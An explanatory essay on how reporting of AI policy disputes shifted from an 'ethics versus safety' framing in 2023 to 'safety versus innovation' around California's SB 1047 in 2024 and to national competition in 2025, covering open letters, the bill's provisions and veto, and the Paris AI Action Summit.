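# From "ethics versus safety" to "safety versus innovation": how reporting of the AI dispute changed after 2024

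## What was the "ethics versus safety" story that reporters told in 2023?

"Ethics versus safety" is shorthand for a division among critics of artificial intelligence (AI). Some study the harm that AI systems already do, for example when a biased program helps decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. Others fear that far more capable systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. People in both groups doubt that AI companies will police themselves, and want governments to regulate them. Yet in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI front-page news, many journalists told a *two-camp story*, in which the two groups were each other's main opponents.

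### The two camps

The *ethics camp* consists of researchers and groups focused on present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and corporate power. Its institutions include the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, and the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini. Probably the camp's best-known paper is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 warning about ever-larger language models by Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, with Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and another colleague. The camp also has its own academic conferences. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI ethics and AI safety, and takes its 1,770 ethics papers from two conference series that both date from 2018.

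The *safety camp* consists of researchers and groups focused on severe or catastrophic harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded one of its older organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two others, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, organised the open letters of 2023. Much of the camp's technical work concerns *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, so they collected many of their 1,780 safety papers from individual researchers and from a list of 35 labs that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Part of the safety camp therefore works inside the companies whose future products it worries about, and the ethics camp has repeatedly criticised it for this.

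The two camps also differed in their funding. In Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), Louise Matsakis traced the safety camp's money to a handful of rich technologists. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, co-founded it. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), Yudkowsky's institute received about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped start. Many safety researchers and donors had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Meanwhile, Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter were laying off their AI ethics teams. Two researchers in the ethics camp, Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji, had pointed out in late 2022 that underfunded junior scholars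 did much of the work to expose language models' failures.

### Two open letters

Some journalists had noticed the division before ChatGPT was released. In a 2022 Vox article (reposted by Genetic Literacy Project, 2022), Kelsey Piper described "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other". She quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceding that some people who work on the long-term problem tend to ignore or play down the immediate ones.

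The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, made the quarrel international news. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk and more than 1,800 others had signed by the end of the month, and the count later passed 31,000. Their worries were more mixed than the coverage suggested. They asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and also whether nonhuman minds might one day replace humanity. They called for independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm, all of which people could support without believing in rogue superintelligence. The first work cited in the letter's footnotes was "Stochastic Parrots".

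Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote that paper, criticized the letter that cited it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, said the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's own supporters. She called ignoring harms that were already happening "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both the short-term and the long-term risks of AI seriously, and that citing researchers did not mean they endorsed the letter.

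In May the safety camp followed with a much shorter statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous scientists in the field, signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which led some critics to suspect that the statement was an advertisement, since warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful.

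### The charge of distraction, and the reply

The ethics camp's main complaint about both letters was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, explain the reasoning. Talent, funding and attention are finite, so devoting them to an improbable future disaster takes them away from the people AI harms today, often members of marginalised groups, and delays justice for them. In a May 2023 article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter argued that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom the technology affects now. They pointed to AI's use of physical resources, including an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day. Bender (2023), in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the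 End-of-Humanity Hype*, argued that regulators need research into real harms, and that warnings of doom are closer to press releases than to research.

Ethics researchers also argued that stories of apocalypse help companies sell AI by exaggerating what it can do. They said a fixation on the technology's powers hides the decisions of the people who build and deploy it, so a company can escape blame for, say, bad medical advice from its chatbot.

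The fullest reply from the safety side came from two volunteers who had helped write the extinction statement and gather signatures. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) noted that most signatories were academics with no job in industry. Their main argument was that present and future harms share root causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. For example, a program meant to allocate health care by need used past spending to measure need, and it discriminated against Black patients because American health care had historically spent less on them. They thought the same kind of failure in a much more capable system could lead to a complete loss of control. Another root cause is competition, which rewards companies for releasing systems before checking them. Brauner and Chan therefore concluded that the same remedies,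 such as independent audits and public oversight of computing power, would help with both sorts of harm.

This is a good argument for shared laws. It answers the complaint about attention less well, because a newspaper or foundation may still cover or fund just one of two problems that have a common cause. Much seems to depend on how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see any attention to it as waste, while someone who thinks the danger is real and perhaps a decade or two away will think a policy that covers only present harms leaves out the worst case.

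A few people worried at the time that the quarrel would do harm. In the Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), the ethicist Wendell Wallach complained that natural allies were fighting each other, and that the appearance of division made it easier for vested interests to dismiss criticism.

### Was there ever a clean split?

In its simplest form, the story divided thinkers into two camps. *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, described one camp for alignment ("safety first") and one for ethics ("social justice").

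Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, made the most detailed case against this picture. They argued that the labels mislead, since "near-term" harms such as discrimination will last a long time and "long-term" ones may arrive within a decade. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction also implies that a biased police algorithm doesn't threaten the safety of the people it misidentifies. They then listed questions that people in the field disagree on, including whether companies hold too much power, whether recent progress is a real leap, and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. Many people's combinations of answers fit neither stereotype.

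Actual cases are easy to find. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher who objected to being cited in the pause letter, had argued that *present-day* AI can worsen existential dangers such as nuclear war. Marian Croak, a vice-president at Google's centre for responsible AI, signed the extinction statement.

Bristow and colleagues thought that traditional and social media had overstated the conflict, and that members of both camps already supported many of the same policies. They regarded the likelihood of rogue AI as one of the root disagreements. They also thought the camps differed in values, since safety researchers tend to focus on the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already the most burdened.

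Bristow and colleagues thought reporters had exaggerated the distance between the two camps, but Bender thought reporters had wrongly treated them as related. Two journalists had asked her about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In the opening of her July 2023 essay, which OODA Loop reproduced, she pointed out that a schism is a break in something that was once whole. In her view, the two had never been a whole, and she considered the word ahistorical. On one side of the supposed debate she saw people with fantasies about all-powerful machines, and on the other she saw people documenting actual harm.

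The evidence partly supports each view. Roytburg and Miller examined who wrote with whom in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, about 83 per cent of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. That separation is real, and reporters did not create it. But Roytburg and Miller sorted people by the keywords in their papers, and 51 per cent of those same authors had used terms from both lists, so the boundary is much blurrier than the 83 per cent figure suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise found that the two literatures were divided on injustice and future capabilities but overlapped heavily on transparency and the weakness of existing governance.

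### Frames, and the people at the edge of the picture

A *frame* is a storyline a writer uses to select what a dispute is about, who the sides are and what should be done. To see why this selection matters, suppose a state senator proposes a bill requiring any company that trains a very large AI model to test it for dangerous abilities and publish the results. A safety group helped draft the bill. A civil-rights group supports it but complains that it does nothing about discrimination in hiring. A trade association for AI companies opposes it and warns that firms will leave the state.

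One reporter opens with the civil-rights group's complaint, interviews a professor who considers extinction a distraction, and gives the trade association a line near the end. Readers learn that critics of AI disagree about which harms matter, and that the remedy is a different set of priorities. Another reporter opens with the threat to leave the state, sets a safety advocate against an investor, and mentions the civil-rights group in a list of supporters. Readers of this article learn that critics are fighting industry, and that the remedy is to pass or defeat the bill. Every sentence in both articles may be accurate, and a newspaper could move from the first kind of article to the second without anyone involved changing their mind.

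The investor in the second article represents the *accelerationists*, a group that the two-camp story mostly left out. They want AI developed and deployed as fast as possible with little regulation. Some of them call their movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and call their opponents "doomers" or "decels". Their most prominent text of 2023 was a 5,200-word manifesto that Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist, published in October. Andreessen wrote that to impede AI "is a form of murder", as 404 Media reported. He also listed names that he believed a long campaign against technology had used, including "existential risk" and "tech ethics". He saw the two camps as one enemy in the same year that reporters were presenting them as opponents.

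Reporters did not entirely overlook people who wanted to race ahead. Semafor and ITPro Today both mentioned them. In the September 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", who talk about AI in terms of competitiveness and national security. But they named the reformers, roughly the ethics camp, as the doomsayers' most prominent opponents.

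In November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Commentators used a different pair of camps to explain the episode. An article in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics* described "AI boomers", eager for the benefits of advanced AI, and "AI doomers", afraid of catastrophe. NBC Chicago's look back at the year described a "huge divide" between people who embraced the rapid pace of AI and people who were wary of it. Neither pairing included the ethics camp, and neither was obviously more accurate than "ethics versus safety". In *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, Bristow and colleagues thought their warning about false binaries also applied to accelerationist and cautious views.

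The claim to test is that, starting with the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, reporters increasingly cast industry and advocates of national competition as the safety camp's main opponents, a role the ethics camp had filled in 2023.

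## How did California's SB 1047 come to be reported as safety against innovation?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Many reporters covered the fight in a *safety-versus-innovation frame*, with people who want AI regulated for safety on one side and people who say regulation would stop progress on the other. Safety advocates were still one side of the dispute, but their opponents were now investors, AI companies and several Democrats in Congress.

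### What the bill required

The bill applied to *frontier models*, the most capable and expensive AI models of their time. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power. A company that adapted one of these models by training it further (*fine-tuning*) took on the same duties only if it used more than $10 million of computing power. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that training the most advanced models of the time took about a tenth of the threshold number of calculations. Wiener was therefore aiming at the next generation of models, which only a few companies could afford to build.

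SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition almost certainly excluded biased hiring software.

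SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan would have to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

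The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that spent $200 million on computing power to train a model could face a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, plus damages. The bill also protected employees who warned the authorities about a dangerous model, even one too small for the other rules to cover. A separate part prepared for the creation of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

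### From a 32–1 vote to a veto

The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement of 2023, sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit. At first they met little resistance. In February Wiener told Semafor that he had thought people might yell at him, but they hadn't (recalled in Albergotti, 2024, *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*). On 21 May the state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

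Opposition grew once the bill reached the Assembly, the legislature's other house. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The Chamber of Commerce had found a flaw in the draft, which exempted a developer from most of the rules if it could give reasonable assurance that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The developer had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. The Assembly committee deleted the exemption in June. It also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto different hardware and claim the copy was exempt.

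Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, and the startup investor Y Combinator then attacked the bill in public letters. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Wiener replied with a letter of his own about their "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in Fortune that the bill would harm the whole country. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement, joined two other professors in calling the bill the "bare minimum". OpenAI came out against the bill, which Google and Meta already opposed.

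Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made extensive changes. The most important change, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), was to let companies design their own safety plans and hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter, was furious. He said Anthropic was behaving like any other AI corporation by lobbying to "gut" the bill.

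Wiener made many of the changes anyway. He dropped a proposed state division for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) treated a different amendment as the most significant, one that barred the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices until a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. In the final text, a similar condition applies to the main penalties but not to court orders, which are listed separately. Legislators had amended the bill ten times by the end of August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

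Both houses passed the final version by wide margins on 28 and 29 August. Elon Musk endorsed the bill, as did unions, women's groups and more than a hundred people in the entertainment industry. Each side had its own polls. When supporters and opponents wrote the question together, Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported it.

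Newsom vetoed the bill the day before his deadline. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions.

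Supporters found Newsom's first objection, that the bill covered too few small models, hard to take seriously. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted that anyone opposed the bill for that reason, since most opponents had worried that it would cover too many. Newsom's argument might be correct even if nobody had lobbied for it, but he did not propose extending the rules to small models.

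### The case against the bill, and the replies

Some objections to the bill were false. Brookings rejected three common claims: that developers would have to prove their models safe, that honest mistakes could send them to jail, and that the bill applied directly to small companies. It considered a fourth, that the shutdown rule would kill open models, ambiguous. Opponents also had arguments that did not depend on misreading the bill.

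Much of the opposition concerned *open models*, whose developers publish the internal parameters so that anyone can download and alter the model. The developer cannot recall these copies or control what people do with them. Li argued that the shutdown rule would make other developers afraid to build on a model that somebody might switch off, and that academic research would suffer most. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* described the bill as gradually phasing out open AI near the frontier. The signatories pointed out that safety researchers themselves rely on open models.

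Supporters replied that a developer only had to be able to shut down copies under its own control. The final text is clear about this, but the version in print when Li wrote was not, because one clause applied the shutdown rule to covered models without qualification. Bengio also argued that releasing an open model can do irreversible harm, which terms of service forbidding illegal use will not prevent. Brookings noted that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well have found it unreasonable to publish a model with dangerous abilities. The opponents were therefore partly right, because the bill could have discouraged companies from publishing the most capable open models, even though it did not ban them. Someone with Bengio's worries would count that discouragement as a benefit.

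Critics also complained that the bill's duties were vague. Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, thought the science of AI safety was too underdeveloped to support legal requirements. Researchers at Caltech said it was virtually impossible to rule out every harmful use of a model. Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

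The claim about jail was wrong, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. The Caltech researchers also overstated the requirement, since the draft said that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full certainty. Courts have applied the "reasonable care" standard for hundreds of years, and existing law probably held AI developers to it already. But courts usually judge care against the established practice of a trade, and in 2024 there was little such practice for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A company might have learned what "reasonable" meant only when a court ruled on its conduct after a disaster. Albergotti suspected that companies spending billions of dollars on a model would not accept that risk, even if they expected judges to be sensible.

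Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain who now runs an AI investment fund, thought the bill was wrong to regulate general-purpose models, which can help with homework or with a crime, instead of particular applications. He told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that the bill addressed hypothetical risks "rather than concrete risks of actual applications" (*California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*). He said he would welcome a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography.

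Astral Codex Ten replied that if a terrorist group fine-tunes a model to plan attacks, a law about applications would have to regulate the terrorists, who are unlikely to comply. The developer is the only party that a state can easily regulate. I think both arguments work for the cases they were meant to address, and the disagreement is about which cases matter more. A landlord who screens tenants with AI is an obvious user to regulate, but if someone uses AI to attack the power grid, regulating the user comes too late.

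Lofgren made a similar point to Ng's and listed demonstrable risks she thought the bill neglected: misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. The ethics camp had used much the same argument against the safety camp in 2023, but now an investor and a member of Congress were using it against a bill to regulate AI companies. Wiener answered that other bills before the legislature dealt with those harms, and told Goldman, "You can't do everything in one bill." The algorithmic discrimination bill later failed.

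Opponents also warned that companies would leave. Google predicted California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. R Street's coalition added that the state relied heavily on taxing capital gains and was already in deficit, so losing even a few start-ups could hurt. Wiener said people in technology had made the same prediction about California's 2018 privacy law, and no exodus had followed. Moving offices would not have helped companies much, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. The bill exempted start-ups unless they spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered one. They might still have suffered if fewer companies published open models.

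The coalition had a cleverer objection to the $100 million threshold. Because computing power quickly gets cheaper, one company might train a model just above the threshold, and a competitor might train an equally capable one six months later for less and escape regulation. Brookings explained that legislators had added the cost test on purpose, so that smaller companies would stay exempt as prices fell. This explains the threshold but does not answer the objection, because a model that could help build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it costs less to train.

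China came up less often than it would a year later. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. He noted that three of the six best open models were already Chinese. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, argued that the bill served national security because it was meant to protect critical infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of recklessness, predicted that the slowdown critics feared would not happen. Neither prediction could be tested because the bill was vetoed.

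OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle dangers to national security, and that separate state laws would create a confusing patchwork. Wiener said he too would prefer a strong federal law, but did not expect one. Congress had passed very little technology regulation for decades, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI.

### How reporters described the sides

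Early in 2024, reporters and commentators were using both the old framing, ethics versus safety, and the new one, safety versus innovation. In February, the month Wiener introduced the bill, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) contrasted "doomers" with Andreessen and his promise of a techno-utopia. In March The Markup (2024), a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, ran an essay that used the old framing. Its author complained that stories of AI apocalypse distract from software that already makes decisions about people, such as the scoring system for subsidised housing in Los Angeles.

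Goldman's July article in Fortune used the newer framing of safety against innovation, but also criticised it. Her first sentence called the bill a flashpoint between people who want regulation to make AI safe and people who see it as "potentially stifling innovation". Wiener told her that the fight reminded him of "Jets vs Sharks", the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, with AI safety experts on one side and some of the biggest venture capitalists in technology on the other. Goldman thought there were more serious concerns behind what might at first look like a clash between doomers and accelerationists. Many people wanted regulation because of bias, privacy violations and lost jobs, while others feared *regulatory capture*, in which big companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

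She wrote little more about those matters in the rest of the article. Discrimination came up again only when Wiener said that other bills covered it. It was mostly the bill's opponents, including Ng, who brought up harms such as deepfakes and voice-cloning scams. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, belonged to neither side, and a reader who skimmed the article would probably forget him. He approved of the bill's aim of making developers more accountable, but thought its drafters had overlooked public bodies, charities and groups of researchers that might also train large models.

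Semafor published a guide to several AI factions in 2023, but Albergotti's August 2024 article for the site described only two sides. Supporters of the bill wanted guardrails before something catastrophic happened, and opponents thought its provisions so draconian that they would "stifle AI innovation altogether". Albergotti argued that the real problem was the bill's vagueness, which let both sides make good arguments. He also paid unusual attention to the conflict within the safety camp. Jaan Tallinn had provided Anthropic's initial funding, and the president of Tallinn's own Future of Life Institute was now denouncing the company.

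That month The Markup ran *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a very different article from its March essay. It concentrated on whistleblowers, especially Kokotajlo. The reporter noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent legislators lengthy letters about the bill but said little about its protections for employees. Kokotajlo believes advanced AI could contribute to human extinction, yet the article connected his complaints with those of Google employees who had spoken out in 2021 after the company fired the leaders of its Ethical AI team. A typical story from 2023 would have put him and them on opposite sides, but this one presented them all as workers in conflict with powerful employers.

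Technology leaders had warned in 2023 that AI might pose profound risks, and companies had promised safeguards. KQED began with the apparent contradiction that some of the same people were now dismissing such worries as science fiction. Lovely made a similar accusation in The Nation, a left-wing magazine. He also described the conflict as one between "AI's capitalists" and a coalition of civil society groups, workers and the public.

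All these articles presented industry as the bill's main opponent, but only some said it was defending innovation. Lovely and The Markup described the companies as mainly protecting their money and their freedom from oversight. More people support innovation than support protecting venture capitalists' returns, so the choice of description affects how readers see the dispute. These articles can show how the framing works, but there are too few of them to show how common it was.

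Reports of the veto were shorter and described the dispute more simply. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) covered the whole argument in one sentence: supporters wanted guardrails against catastrophe, and opponents said these could stifle innovation. Brice (2024) wrote in Fortune's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that people in technology had debated whether the bill would "save human lives or crush AI advancement". The headline included the phrase "innovation killer", attributed to the industry.

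Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) instead reported that the bill had divided the industry, with Google, Meta and OpenAI against it and Anthropic and Musk cautiously in favour. But Brice wrote that Anthropic had declined to say explicitly whether it supported or opposed the final version. Anthropic had sent Newsom a carefully hedged letter, and a hedged position is difficult to report as one of two sides.

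The change from 2023 probably came partly from the kind of event reporters had to cover. When they covered an open letter about the future of humanity, the question was what people should worry about, and the ethics and safety camps gave different answers. With a bill, the question is whether it should pass, so reporters look for people lobbying for and against it. A researcher who thinks the bill addresses the wrong problem may be doing neither.

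### Where the words came from

Wiener put both safety and innovation in the official title of SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill's first finding was that California leads the world in AI "innovation and research". He presumably hoped to reassure the industry. He told KQED that innovation and safety were "not mutually exclusive", but repeated assurances like this also remind people that the two might conflict.

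Opponents also talked about innovation, but much less reassuringly. R Street's coalition said the bill could "stifle innovation", and Li used the same phrase. Andreessen Horowitz said it would "stifle open-source AI development", and Meta told legislators that it would "deter AI innovation". Y Combinator said in a letter signed by more than 130 start-up founders that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Reporters who wrote that opponents feared the bill would stifle innovation were often repeating the opponents' own words.

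Democrats in Congress made the argument harder to dismiss as corporate self-interest. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more hurtful than helpful", a phrase the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) quoted to its clients. Newsom later used "well-intentioned" in his veto message and warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

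Newsom was already talking this way two weeks before the veto, when he told a technology conference that he wanted to maintain California's "dominance" and its "innovation", but also felt a responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quoted the labour leader Lorena Gonzalez, who said that "innovation" was Newsom's favourite word. The day before the SB 1047 veto became public, his office announced that he had vetoed a bill about human operators in self-driving trucks. In that veto message, he wrote that California could have both strong worker protections and technological leadership, and called the choice between them a "false binary". Newsom and Wiener both rejected the idea that the state had to choose, but reporters still had plenty of quotations from both men that they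 could use to describe a choice.

### Who had won?

Some journalists declared a winner before the fight had properly begun. In May 2024, days before California's Senate voted on SB 1047, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* covered Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI, where he had been one of the last people with the influence to question Sam Altman's push to release AI quickly. In the article's account, the ethics camp had lost too. Companies had sidelined their ethical critics, or the critics had left in protest, and accelerationists now controlled much of the industry's money. This described the companies reasonably well, but it was premature about politics, since the article did not mention SB 1047, which the Senate was about to pass almost unanimously.

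The verdict became more common after the veto. In December, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) referred to Andreessen Horowitz's "winning crusade" against the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had been among the bill's loudest critics, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the discussion of regulation. Opponents had spent months warning that the bill would stifle the industry, but in January 2025 TechCrunch, a website that covers start-ups, ran the headline "Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024".

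Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year by a critic of alarming AI coverage, argued that people who feared an AI apocalypse had caused their own defeat by going too far in 2023 and provoking a backlash. Its two cautionary tales were SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act. The backlash was real, but it doesn't fully explain the veto. The bill had passed both houses comfortably and polled well, and it failed because one man, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had close ties to the industry, decided against it.

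Bailey (2024) predicted in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* that the veto might open the way to more pragmatic rules. Newsom convened a working group on frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

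## How did Paris and Washington bring national competition into the story in 2025?

Most of the people who warned that SB 1047 would stifle AI ran companies that build it, invested in them or lobbied for them. In 2025 Donald Trump and his officials repeated the warning but gave a new reason for it. They argued that the United States was racing other countries, above all China, and could lose if it was too cautious. This is the *competition frame*, the storyline in which AI is a race that one country or company will win.

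### "Global AI dominance"

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and the same day revoked Joe Biden's executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a page in a legal database. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It committed the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

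The order changed little by itself. Trump told his advisers to review everything federal agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever might hinder American dominance. He gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He wrote that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not name a rival, and he used the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order.

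In January 2025, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, set off record losses in the shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia. An influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) collects this and other signs that talk of a race was intensifying. Some predate Trump's second term. In autumn 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task.

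### From a safety summit to an action summit

Britain hosted the first in a series of intergovernmental summits on AI, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, and the AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris summit with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the summit's central themes as innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and making AI accessible to all.

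Trump did not cause this change of agenda. Kraus points out that France began planning the summit well before the American election, and that its government had already turned against strict rules. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing regulation of general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although it had proposed such regulation 18 months earlier. In the meantime the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs and a founding member of Macron's party, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company.

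Some people in the industry also welcomed the move away from the approach of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Andrew Ng, the investor who had opposed SB 1047, wrote in *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* (2025) that the summit had slowed European AI without making anyone safer, because it wasted time on "science-fiction AI fears". He hoped the Paris summit would speed things up.

### What Vance told the summit

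JD Vance had been vice-president for three weeks when he addressed the summit. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he tells delegates almost at once that his subject is "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he recalls was the title of an earlier summit. The line that journalists and commentators repeated most comes later: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance took for granted that a country can win the future of AI, and he thought that building power plants and chip factories was the way to do it.

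Much of Vance's speech repeated the case against SB 1047 on a larger scale. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and complained that European laws on online content and privacy were too costly for small firms. He also promoted American interests, saying that the most powerful AI systems would be American and run on American chips, and that other governments should stop "tightening the screws" on American companies. He warned those governments against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes, because such a partnership meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He never named China, but his examples were CCTV and 5G equipment.

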